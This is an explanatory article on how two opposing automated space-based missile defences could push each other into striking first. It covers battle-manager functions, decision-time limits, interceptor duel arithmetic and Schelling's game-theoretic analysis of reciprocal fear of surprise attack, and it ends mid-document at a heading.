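# Preemptive attack between opposing automated missile defences

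## What does a missile defence battle manager decide, and how fast?

Preemptive attack between opposing automated missile defences is a scenario from nuclear and space strategy. Two rival states each let software run their defence against the other's missiles, because a missile in flight leaves people very little time to act. Some of the weapons in each defence could also damage the other side's defence, for example by hitting its satellites. On both sides, the software can respond to a warning by ordering weapons to fire without human approval. A false or ambiguous warning could therefore lead one side's software to fire, and the other side's software would then be responding to a real attack. It is an open question whether two such systems could drive each other into attacking first when neither government had decided to.

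A missile defence joins sensors, which detect launches and follow objects in flight, to interceptors, which destroy a missile or its warhead, usually by colliding with it. The battle manager is the software that connects them. It turns sensor data into tracks, which are running records of where each object is and where it is going. It then decides which tracks are threats and assigns weapons to them. Concern about two of these systems facing each other is decades old. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) examined, for the US Congress, the Reagan administration's plan to put anti-missile weapons in orbit. It found that the plan's managers had not seriously studied a situation in which the Soviet Union had a comparable defence in space. The office warned that this situation "could place a high premium on striking first" at the other side's defences.

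### One engagement, step by step

The same study divided the battle manager's work into functions and gave an invented example of each. The system was never built, but the functions have hardly changed. Scoles (2026), in *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work*, describes much the same steps for the orbiting interceptors that companies now hope to build for Golden Dome, the US programme for a national missile shield.

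An engagement starts when an infrared telescope on a satellite picks out a rising missile's hot exhaust plume from the ground and clouds behind it. In a simplified detection routine that the Office of Technology Assessment printed, the sensor sweeps the country region by region. The program declares a launch when a source as bright as a missile appears in the same region on three consecutive sweeps.

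The battle manager next has to track each target and predict its path, because an interceptor must fly to a point well ahead of the target. An interceptor travelling at 8 kilometres a second takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and a warhead moves 1,750 kilometres in that time. The software also has to match observations from different satellites. If two satellites observe the same missile and the software fails to match their observations, the count of attackers is wrong.

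Once a missile's engines stop, it can release warheads and decoys together, and telling them apart becomes the main difficulty. The office thought an attack might include hundreds of thousands of decoys. Software can try to distinguish them from warheads by the recoil of the vehicle that releases each object, or by how the objects move in the upper atmosphere, where a light decoy slows sooner than a heavy warhead.

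The battle manager uses the tracks to estimate whether the other side is attacking and with what, and which of its own interceptors are in range. It then assigns weapons to incoming missiles. In the office's example, it sends interceptors 7888 and 7930 against missile 754. Under a tactic called adaptive preferential defence, the computers would first protect the valuable targets that had only one warhead coming at them, then those with two, and so on until the interceptors ran out, leaving the most heavily attacked places undefended.

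The battle manager also needs authorisation to fire. In the study, it would fire on direction from higher authority if that was available, and on prior authorisation if it was not. In the study's example, if three or more intercontinental missiles rise within one minute, the computers order the interceptors to launch when they detect the fourth. People would have written that rule in peacetime, and nobody would approve the particular launch.

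After launch, the battle manager sends the interceptor updated guidance until it can home in on the target by itself. Finally, the battle manager assesses whether the interceptor destroyed the target, and either removes the target from its list or leaves it there for another attempt.

Military planners summarise this sequence as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Jones, Kress and colleagues modelled it at the US Naval Postgraduate School in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (2020). They started with the time an incoming threat allows and divided it among the steps. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, with software assisting in the moderate-stress scenarios and deciding alone in the high-stress one.

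### How long the flight lasts

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes. The boost phase, when the engines burn, takes three to five minutes. The midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space, takes 20 to 30 minutes on routes from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at about 100 kilometres and lasts less than a minute.

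People still have time to deliberate during the midcourse phase. A photograph caption in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) describes soldiers who "pulled the trigger" on a midcourse interceptor in a December 2023 test. The terminal phase is too short for deliberation, but a commander could choose among prepared tactics for it in the minutes before it begins.

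An ICBM takes under thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Submarines can fire from much closer, which leaves the defence less time. Ignoring the curve of the Earth, free flight over 2,000 kilometres on the most efficient path takes about eleven minutes (the square root of twice the range divided by gravitational acceleration). A flatter, "depressed" path is quicker still. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) found that such flights could take as little time as bombers need to escape their bases or ICBMs need to launch.

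Hypersonic gliders ride a rocket up and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* that the American versions would take roughly 15 to 30 minutes to hit targets thousands of kilometres away, which is no faster than a ballistic warhead. Tracy and Wright (2020) simulated such flights in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. According to the account of their results in the South China Morning Post's *Are hypersonic missiles a game changer?*, drag makes the gliders slower than ICBMs over long distances, and existing warning satellites can see them for most of the way. However, the Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the United States to detect a glider's launch but not to be able to predict its path, so the battle manager learns late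 what the target is and where to send an interceptor.

### Why the boost phase leaves a person almost nothing

Boost-phase interception is attractive because one hit can remove all of a missile's warheads and decoys, but it allows the least time. The American Physical Society defines decision time as the time left after the first estimate of the missile's path. Someone could use that time to check whether the object is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a spoof, and whether the defence is working properly.

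For a liquid-fuelled missile such as North Korea's Hwasong-15, modern sensors detect the launch after about 45 seconds, and a firing solution (a usable aim point for the interceptor) is available after about 65. Solid fuel burns faster, so the engines of the Hwasong-18 stop after about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the Hwasong-15. Sensors can detect the Hwasong-18's launch after about 30 seconds, and a firing solution is available after about 45. The society's baseline calculations assume that interceptors launch "almost automatically" as soon as there is a firing solution, with a decision time of zero.

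Waiting is possible, but it costs interceptors. Let T be the last moment at which a hit still works and F the moment of the firing solution, both counted from the missile's launch, and let D be the decision time. The interceptor has T − F − D seconds to fly. Its reach grows roughly with that time and the area that it covers grows with the square of its reach, so the number of orbiting interceptors needed to leave no gaps goes roughly as 1/(T − F − D)². For the Hwasong-15, T is 285 seconds. A decision time of 30 seconds cuts the flight from 220 seconds to 190, and the formula gives an increase of about a third. The society's own estimates, which leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the country, behave in much the same way:

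| Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit, no decision time | Interceptors in orbit, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Against solid-fuel missiles, the same half-minute more than doubles the fleet needed, because it is taken from a much shorter flight. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the society's study, has since applied the argument to Russia in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026). He writes that an ICBM from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle with only 150 seconds of boost. The defence could not fire in the first 45 seconds, and would usually need another 30 or more to establish that the rocket was an ICBM on an attack trajectory. That leaves the interceptor at most 75 seconds to reach the missile.

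Physics does not strictly rule out a human decision in the boost phase. A state could make time for one by buying tens of thousands of extra interceptors, and the American Physical Society says better sensors and machine learning might add some time, though nobody has estimated how much. But the attacker can take that time away by building missiles that burn faster, and giving a person half a minute to decide will always be expensive for a designer with a fixed budget. The half-minute would give that person a chance to stop a shot at a false target. Such a shot could have serious consequences even if it hit nothing, because interceptors aimed at a North Korean missile would fly over China, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia.

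### Who holds the permission to fire

Engagement authority is the permission to fire. People can hold it themselves or delegate it to software under conditions they set beforehand. Each engagement needs the approval of a human in the loop. A human on the loop can only veto what the software is about to do, and a human out of the loop has no part in the engagement.

The arrangement these labels describe can change within an hour. General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, has said its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, compare this to a slider and object that his description leaves open who moves it. They support the programme, and think its orbiting weapons would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot.

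The Office of Technology Assessment had found four places where a person might step in:

- moving the system from peacetime status to alert
- releasing the weapons
- switching to a back-up algorithm after a malfunction
- choosing the tactics for the terminal phase

Moving to alert is the only decision that people could take minutes or hours over. After that, the office expected the system to run "almost completely automatically". Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, already did so in its highest alert mode, and it had 15 seconds to react to some threats. Two decades later, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) proposed that software should also check each shot against the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. People would only be able to override the software.

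The supervisor's override is a weak safeguard in the boost phase. The supervisor has about 15 seconds between the detection of a solid-fuelled missile and the moment to fire. Lamb estimates that the sensors usually need longer than that to show that the missile is part of an attack. The supervisor could stop the shot but would have little basis for doing so.

Automation removes human damping, the slowing, doubting and checking that people add between a warning and a response. An operator under pressure can also misread the situation, and the Office of Technology Assessment cited that risk as an argument against letting people switch algorithms in mid-battle. But a person may know that a test is under way, or that relations with the supposed attacker are calm, while an automated battle manager takes such facts into account only if someone has programmed it to.

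### Interception, defence suppression and strikes on territory

The word "attack" covers acts that different people or systems control. A battle manager is designed to shoot down missiles, and it handles that process from first detection to kill assessment, within whatever engagement authority people have given it.

Defence suppression is an attack on the defensive system itself, on its satellites, radars or interceptors, either to open the way for other weapons or to disarm it. The Office of Technology Assessment's list of battle management functions includes self-defence, in which the software detects a rising anti-satellite weapon, works out its target and sends an interceptor against it. This function responds to a weapon already in flight, but an attack on an enemy satellite that has not fired would use the same steps of choosing a target, assigning a weapon and launching it, provided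 that the interceptor could reach and home in on the satellite. The software would mainly need an added rule that counts such a satellite as a threat. Whether a battle manager controls defence suppression therefore depends largely on the rules its owners load into it, which outsiders cannot see.

The battle manager does not control strikes on the other side's territory. In the United States only the president can authorise a strategic missile launch, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains, and crews verify the order before carrying it out. That decision is also made under time pressure, but on a different timescale. NTI starts with a thirty-minute flight and subtracts the time needed to launch, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines. This leaves warning crews, commanders and the president at most 18 to 28 minutes in total.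 The president alone would have at most ten minutes, according to Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer interviewed by The Japan Times (2017).

Those ten minutes apply to launch on warning, the policy option of firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* uses another common name for this option, launch under attack. Congress was worried enough about it to order a study of ways to give the president more time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out the study, and their *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* records the fear that the United States might launch on a false warning.

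A preemptive strike comes earlier than a launch on warning. One side attacks because it believes the other is about to, though nothing is in the air yet. If the warning is false, a launch on warning is also a first strike. Strategists speak of crisis stability when neither side gains by attacking first, even if war seems likely. Targets other than cities and missile silos can affect that stability. If each side's defence is valuable while intact but easy to destroy, a battle manager with permission to suppress the other side's defence could start a war in orbit, though in the United States the decision to strike territory would still rest with the president.

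## How could a defensive system come to strike first?

A missile defence could lead its owner to strike first in two ways. First, if each side's orbiting weapons can destroy the other's, the side that fires first may destroy the enemy's defence and keep its own. Second, a defence too thin to stop an enemy's whole arsenal might still stop the few missiles that survive a surprise missile attack, which makes launching one look less suicidal. A battle manager could start the fight in orbit if its rules allowed it, but only a national leader could order the missile attack, perhaps after losing in orbit.

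### Interceptors as anti-satellite weapons

A boost-phase interceptor has to reach an accelerating missile within minutes of an unannounced launch. A satellite is an easier target because it follows an orbit that anyone with good tracking can calculate, and an attacker can wait until it comes close. In its 1988 study, the Office of Technology Assessment expected most missile defence weapons to work against satellites before they had the power and precision to stop missiles. It thought the Soviet Union might put simpler collision weapons in orbit just to attack the American defence, rather than copy it.

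China has tested a weapon that may be able to both intercept missiles and attack satellites. In October 2026, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, the first publicly known attempt of its kind, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that US officials also see the weapon as a threat to American satellites.

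Outsiders found the test hard to interpret. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, confirmed it publicly, but his remarks left Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, unsure whether the missile was the target or only cover for the firing. Independent satellite watchers had missed the event. Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, reports that the tracking company LeoLabs rechecked its data and found only minor oddities on two dates. Military sensors evidently detected more, but an observer who sees a projectile leave a satellite may still not know at first what it is for.

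Some American writers advocate using interceptors offensively. The Modern War Institute's *From Shield to Spear* proposes using Golden Dome's orbiting weapons against China's command networks and sensors, to disrupt Chinese forces' coordination before they can act. The essay presents this as a way to make the success of a Chinese first strike less certain. A Chinese planner who took the proposal seriously would also have a reason to destroy the interceptors early.

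### Use or lose

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) gives the classic statement of the problem. It describes two orbiting defences, each vulnerable only to the other. Both owners would have "powerful incentives" to use their systems before losing them, and whoever struck first might largely disarm the other.

The condition "and to nothing else" matters because if missiles fired from Earth can also destroy a state's satellites, shooting down the enemy's orbiting weapons does not make those satellites safe, and the state gains less by striking first. The condition does not strictly hold today. The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite with a direct-ascent weapon, which climbs to its target without first going into orbit, as *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) recounts. But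 these were single satellites, and against a constellation of thousands, a state might find that only its own orbiting weapons, or a nuclear explosion, could do enough damage in time.

If both sides attacked each other's defences at the same time and both succeeded, they would end up roughly where they are now, with missiles and no effective defence. An unequal outcome would be more dangerous, because one side would have no defence while the other could still stop part of any retaliation. The Office of Technology Assessment found it difficult to predict whether such fighting could be kept from spreading to missile silos or cities.

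Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, said in February 1985 that any missile defence must be survivable, because vulnerable defences would be "tempting targets for a first strike". The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran Reagan's programme, adopted this criterion, along with Nitze's requirement that adding to the defence should cost less than countering it. Supporters of missile defence argued that if the United States kept to both, it would never deploy a defence that it had to use before an enemy destroyed it.

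The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that nobody would deploy an obviously vulnerable system. It thought the real issue was how confident each side could remain that both sides' defences would go on surviving. Nitze's survivability criterion is sensible but hard to apply, because survival depends partly on weapons the other side has yet to build. The American analyses of the 1980s avoided the hardest case by assuming the United States would stay ahead.

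### The arithmetic of a duel

The advantage of shooting first depends on how many interceptors each satellite carries. Suppose each side has 100 platforms (satellites that carry interceptors), all within range of each other, and each interceptor has a 0.7 probability of destroying the platform it is fired at. One side fires one interceptor at each enemy platform, and the other side does not react before the shots arrive.

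If each platform carries one interceptor, the attacker uses up all 100 and destroys 70 platforms on average. This leaves the attacker with no interceptors and the victim with 30, so the attacker would have done better to wait.

Suppose instead that each platform carries ten interceptors, about the number the Office of Technology Assessment described for the American design of 1988. The attacker fires 100 of its 1,000 interceptors and again destroys 70 platforms, but now ten interceptors are lost with each platform. The victim has 300 interceptors left, while the attacker has 900.

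In general, suppose each side has N platforms with m interceptors each, and a shot destroys its target with probability p. If each attacking platform fires one interceptor at a different enemy platform, the attacker has N(m − 1) interceptors left. The victim has, on average, N(1 − p) platforms left, with N(1 − p)m interceptors. The attacker is left with more interceptors than the victim when m − 1 > m(1 − p), which simplifies to mp > 1. This condition holds when an average shot destroys more than one interceptor.

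| Interceptors per platform (m) | Destroyed per shot (mp) | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 100 | 60 |
| 10 | 7 | 900 | 300 |

Two interceptors per platform are enough to favour the attacker. With only one, attacking never gives an advantage, however accurate the weapons, because p cannot be more than one. Cold War strategists similarly worried about land-based missiles with several warheads, because one attacking warhead could destroy several in their silo.

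The rule is based only on numbers of interceptors, so it describes the temptation to strike first between two states that both value their defences. A state that mainly wants its own missiles to get through might be happy to trade 100 of its interceptors for 70 of its opponent's, because it never meant to rely on its defence. The rule therefore does not show that a state with other aims would hold back.

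### Return fire, range and decoys

The victim in this example does not fire back. Suppose instead that its 30 surviving platforms fire one interceptor at each of the attacker's 100 platforms. They destroy 70, each with nine interceptors still on board. The attacker drops from 900 interceptors to 270 and the victim has 200 left, so the attacker loses most of its lead.

An attacker who expects return fire will therefore fire more shots at the start. If it fires 300 interceptors, three at each platform, it leaves the victim with fewer than three platforms (100 × 0.3³ = 2.7). Their 27 interceptors can destroy about 19 of the attacker's platforms. The attacker finishes with nearly 570 interceptors and the victim with none. When platforms carry many interceptors, a massive surprise attack works far better than a limited one.

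The victim could also fire before the attack arrives. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, consider interceptors whose engines add between 4 and 8 kilometres a second to their speed. At 6 kilometres a second, ignoring the motion of the platforms, an interceptor covers 1,000 kilometres in under three minutes. If the victim fires its own 100 shots in that time, each side is left with 270 interceptors. But this is launch on warning in orbit, with the same danger from a false report and less than three minutes to respond.

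A less provocative response is to shoot at the incoming interceptors. If the victim fires one interceptor at each, also with a 70 per cent success rate, only 30 get through, and they destroy 21 platforms. The victim is left with 711 interceptors and the attacker with 900. Assuming the same success rate favours the victim, because an interceptor in flight is a much smaller target than a satellite. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that the first generation of American platforms would be too far apart to give each other much protection, though a later, denser generation might.

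The least realistic assumption is that every platform is in range, because most of an orbiting defence is over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The analyst Todd Harrison estimates, according to Scientific American, that keeping an average of two interceptors within reach of every possible launch point would take about 1,900 in orbit.

Limited range does not change the rule, since each shot still uses one interceptor and destroys mp enemy interceptors. But it makes the attack much smaller. If only 10 of the enemy's 100 platforms are in range, the first salvo destroys seven of them, and the 90 out of range are now on alert.

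The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the Soviet Union could choose orbits in which its weapons would temporarily outnumber American ones in one area. Attacking at a time of its choosing, it might destroy or exhaust only the American platforms within range of its missile fields, and then launch its missiles. Other American satellites would soon move into the gap, but the missiles would need the gap only for the few minutes of their boost phase. The office concluded that if a missile defence and a competent system for attacking it were both in space, "the side that struck first might eliminate the other", even if the attacking system was less advanced than the defence.

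If each platform has d convincing decoys, only one shot in d + 1 goes to a real target, so the attacker comes out ahead when mp > d + 1. With ten interceptors per platform and p at 0.7, the attacker only breaks even against six decoys per platform. It is doubtful that anyone could make decoys this convincing. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a satellite near the Earth would be hard to imitate if the enemy could study it for a long time. Decoys released during an attack would often have too little time to draw the weapons away.

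Shielding and manoeuvre lower p, but for a platform with ten interceptors they would have to push it below 0.1 to make attack unprofitable. They also add weight. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) lists the mass of fast-manoeuvring interceptors among the main difficulties of any orbiting defence, even without added armour or spare fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to say in general whether such measures would save a system, because that depended on the details of both sides' weapons and tactics.

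According to the same study, if the defence relied on a few large tracking satellites, these would be its most vulnerable part and a better target than the platforms. Hitting one could leave many interceptors without guidance, which would have the same effect as a very large m.

### Brilliant Pebbles

The remedy the duel rule suggests is to give every interceptor its own satellite. The United States chose this design at the end of the 1980s and called it Brilliant Pebbles. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) describes several thousand of them in low orbit. Each interceptor would sit inside a "life jacket" that supplied power, cooling and communications, and would shed it when setting off towards a target. Each would also carry its own sensors and battle management software, so an enemy could not disable hundreds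 at once by destroying a carrier or a tracking satellite.

In a letter accompanying the report, the secretary of defense promised "increased survivability through proliferation" and estimated that the design would cut the cost of a first system from $69 billion to about $55 billion. Two groups of outside experts reviewed the concept and found no fundamental flaw. The United States never deployed it, but Lair and colleagues consider it roughly the same as the space-based part of Golden Dome now under consideration.

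Brilliant Pebbles is a good solution to the use-or-lose problem between two defences of this kind, because an attacker would always use up more interceptors than it destroyed. But the design depends on autonomy, which the same letter lists as an advantage. An interceptor that can fight without a central computer can also fight without a person, unless its designers build in a lock that only a person can open. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization planned a command centre with people in control, and was still running experiments to work out which decisions they would make.

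The arithmetic also depends on the attacker using interceptors like the ones it destroys. A nuclear explosion in space could damage many satellites at once. An American test in 1962 damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or launched in the following weeks, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*. Satellites launched after the explosion were also at risk, so spreading a constellation out would not fully protect it. The paper adds that a state facing an effective space-based defence might be tempted to station nuclear weapons in orbit. In July 2026 an opinion article, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Revives Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapons Concerns*, applied the lesson of the 1962 test to today's large constellations.

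The Office of Technology Assessment had worried more about nuclear weapons launched from the ground. Their blast and radiation would reach so far that they would not need to home in on a satellite, so jamming would be useless against them. The office did not think any practical amount of shielding or manoeuvre would save satellites in low orbit from a large number of these weapons. Such an attack would also endanger the attacker's own satellites, so it would suit a state with few satellites to lose.

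### Firing first to protect the defence

A defence can also begin a conflict by enforcing rules meant to protect it. In the 1980s, American designers proposed "keep-out zones" around their platforms to keep away space mines, which are satellites that follow another satellite and explode on command or when attacked. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the zones amounted to one country controlling parts of space, and that their proponents had not analysed how the Soviet Union might challenge them. If a satellite entered a zone and ignored a warning, the defence would have to give up the zone or fire at something that had not yet attacked.

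The office thought the Soviet Union might also strike early, attacking the American system while it was still under construction if it seemed threatening enough. There would then be few platforms to destroy, and they would have little chance of protecting each other.

A defence that reacts very quickly could also strike first by mistake. Lair and colleagues examined a defence that releases its interceptors 15 seconds after a missile launch, and warned that it might fire at peaceful space launches or at sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments. If it destroyed a rocket carrying a rival's military satellites, the rival could reasonably think that an attack on its own defence had begun.

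### When the weapons are beams

Lasers and particle beams, known together as directed-energy weapons, would make a duel faster. An interceptor can be used only once, but a laser can keep firing for as long as its fuel or power lasts, so m could be very large. The beam also arrives almost instantly, so the victim would have no three-minute flight in which to respond, although the beam must stay on the target long enough to do damage. The attacker would be limited mainly by how quickly it could shift its beam from one target to the next.

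The Office of Technology Assessment considered what could happen if two countries both had directed-energy defences in space. At best, each defence would destroy the other, and both countries would again depend on the threat of nuclear retaliation. At worst, the side that fired first would destroy the other's defence and its other military satellites while keeping its own, and could then make nuclear threats against a country with no defence. The outcome would depend largely on tactics and on how well each side could jam, deceive or disable the other's sensors. The office thought that if both sides feared the worst outcome, that fear might make a crisis unstable.

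Such a duel was a remote prospect in 1988 but may be less remote now. Deng (2026), in *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, reports a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that China could deploy directed-energy weapons in space by the late 2020s. Deng writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and treats the assessment as an excuse for America's own build-up. The assessment concerns weapons against satellites, which need much less power than weapons against missiles, but that lower power would be enough for a duel in orbit.

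Soviet leaders had feared that American beam weapons would also strike the ground. *The strategic offense initiative* (Westwick, 2008) describes a 1985 calculation by two American analysts that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire. The following year, physicists told the State Department that lasers would be ineffective against missile silos but might threaten aircraft or submarines in port. Interceptors that destroy by collision are even less suited to ground targets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) pointed out that they would have to survive re-entry and then cope with air drag and poor accuracy. The realistic targets for an orbiting defence are therefore in space, and a strike on territory would still require missiles.

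### Attacking from behind a partial defence

A missile defence can encourage a first strike even if it fires only when the enemy retaliates. The Office of Technology Assessment graded defences by what they could protect. A "Level 2" defence could save most of a country's land-based missiles or many of its cities, but not both. If both sides had Level 2 defences, the office saw a far more serious potential for instability than with weaker ones.

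In a simplified example, each side has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 300. If either launched everything at the other's cities, 700 warheads would get through. But if one side strikes first at the other's missiles, and gets enough warheads past the defence to destroy three-quarters of them, the victim can send back only 250, and the attacker can in principle stop them all. The attacker's own silos are already empty, so it can use its whole defence to protect its cities. Each side could therefore hope to survive a war only by striking first, even though their defences are equal.

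Much stronger defences would remove this danger. A first strike would achieve little if both sides could protect nearly all their missiles, and there would be hardly any reason to attack if they could protect nearly everything. But a country building a strong defence has to pass through the middle stage, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought might last for many years.

The risk of a first strike also depends on what the defence protects. A defence that covers only missile silos is relatively stabilising because it preserves the ability to retaliate, whereas one that covers only cities leaves the missiles exposed, so their owner has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed. The office thought the Soviet Union might end up in this position if it extended the type of defence it had around Moscow to other cities.

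Like the middle stage, Golden Dome might cope with retaliation weakened by a first strike even if a full attack would swamp it. According to Scientific American, a constellation of a few thousand interceptors would not be meant to stop a large strike from Russia or China. The orbiting interceptors are limited mainly by how many are in range at once, so they would do better against surviving missiles launched a few at a time from scattered places than against a single massed launch. Ifri (2026), a French foreign policy institute, lists disruption of the nuclear balance among the project's major strategic risks.

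There are good reasons to doubt that any leader would act on this logic. Submarines at sea and bombers in the air might survive a first strike, and according to the Office of Technology Assessment, some experts thought that these alone were enough to deter one. The defence would also have to work almost perfectly in its first real battle. If it stopped 90 per cent of the 250 warheads in the example, 25 would still arrive. In 1988 the Office saw a significant chance that the software of such a system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in battle.

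The Heritage Foundation raised a different objection. It calculated that the United States would need about 4,200 accurate warheads to destroy the Soviet Union's 1,398 land-based missiles, at three for each, and had only 1,040. This count covered American capability in a single year. The foundation accepted the underlying logic and applied it to the Soviet Union, arguing that the Soviets did have enough warheads and that a comprehensive Soviet defence would therefore greatly increase the threat of a Soviet first strike.

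The side with the weaker defence may attack first. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a case in which the United States had a clear lead. Soviet leaders might fear an American first strike and attack before it came to reduce the damage, or at least to use up American interceptors so that their own remaining missiles would be more effective. If they could be persuaded that the United States would never strike first, the American lead would make the situation more stable.

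An earlier attempt at persuasion had failed. Westwick quotes a letter of June 1985 in which the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Reagan that a weapon is "evaluated by its capabilities, but not by public statements". Reagan replied that the United States did not intend to use the programme to gain an advantage, but Gorbachev was still objecting to possible offensive uses when they met at Reykjavik the next year.

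An attack on satellites would make this kind of fear much worse. Destroying a country's orbiting defence is the natural way to begin a missile attack on it, because more missiles would then get through. A government that had just lost its interceptors would have to decide, while it could still fire its own missiles, whether an attack was about to follow.

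## When does fear of being struck first make attack rational?

A government can start a war it does not want if it believes the other side is about to attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational players could end up at war purely because of what each expected the other to do. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

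Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has this fear. Two states with vulnerable defences in orbit are in much the same position.

### The threshold

Suppose that neither side loses anything if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, the attacker loses a and the other side loses c. If both attack, each loses b. With a first-strike advantage of the kind orbiting interceptors can create, a is the smallest of these three losses and c is the largest.

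| Cost to one side | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | a | b |
| Wait | 0 | c |

Let q be the probability, in this side's judgement, that the other will attack. Waiting leads to a loss of c if the other attacks and no loss otherwise, so its expected loss is qc. Attacking leads to a loss of b if the other was going to attack and a if it was not, so its expected loss is (1 − q)a + qb. Attacking therefore has the smaller expected loss when qc > (1 − q)a + qb, which rearranges to q > a/(a + c − b).

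With losses of 60, 80 and 100, the threshold is 60/80, or 75 per cent, so a side should strike only if it is fairly sure that an attack is coming. With losses of 20, 60 and 100, the threshold falls to 20/60, or 33 per cent. Being struck first is equally bad in both cases, but striking first works much better in the second. A government in the second case should therefore attack even if it thinks the enemy probably will not, provided it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 33 per cent. The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative.

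Schelling gives the same condition in terms of odds. Striking first is rational when the odds of an enemy attack exceed the loss from wrongly attacking, a, divided by the loss from wrongly waiting, c − b. If a side's forces could survive a first strike so well that c equalled b, the probability threshold would be 100 per cent, and even certainty of an attack would give that side no reason to strike first. As a approaches zero, so does the probability of enemy attack needed to make striking first rational.

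Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960), he used a simpler version in which a first strike brings the same loss whether or not the enemy was about to attack, so b equals a and the threshold is a/c. He warned that if the threshold was low, a government could reasonably attack on the kind of ambiguous evidence that every warning system occasionally produces.

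Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add to an American first strike, but Soviet missiles and bombers could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union would have more to lose by waiting and the United States more to gain by striking, so the threshold for attacking would fall on both sides. An orbiting platform that carries ten interceptors would also add to its owner's first strike and be easy to destroy in a surprise attack.

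### Does the fear feed on itself?

Schelling found that a small fear on each side did not grow when calculating players took account of each other's fear, although such growth seems natural and he had tried to build a model that produced it.

He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being the victim of surprise at −0.5. Compared with peace, the last three are losses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so attacking is the better choice when the chance of being attacked exceeds 50 per cent. He then gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or an accident. In this model, fear of being struck first either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. If each player's chance is 20 per cent, both can see that neither has reason to attack. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other has to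 strike first in self-defence, and the unreliable player knows this and attacks too.

A long crisis can make attack rational even when the risk of being struck on any one day is small. When Schelling let the players move in turn, the chances of a mistaken attack added up over the remaining turns. If one side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking by mistake on each day of a crisis, the total risk passes one third on the 21st day. Suppose its rival does better to attack once the risk passes one third. If the rival expects the crisis to last three weeks and sees no way out of it, it would do best to attack on the first day.

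Fear compounds when players react from nervousness. When a householder confronts a burglar, for example, the householder's shaking hand alarms the burglar, whose alarm frightens the householder further. Schelling thought that a warning system could have the same effect on an entirely rational government, and called it the "mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". With a given set of sensors, a government can miss fewer attacks only by accepting weaker evidence, which means more false alarms. If it does this whenever an attack seems more likely, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to accept weaker evidence too.

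When each side chooses its warning system separately, both end up with more sensitive systems than they would have chosen together. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, both would be better off with no warning systems at all, unless a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. In that case, the chance that the victim will detect an attack deters the attacker.

### What an alarm adds

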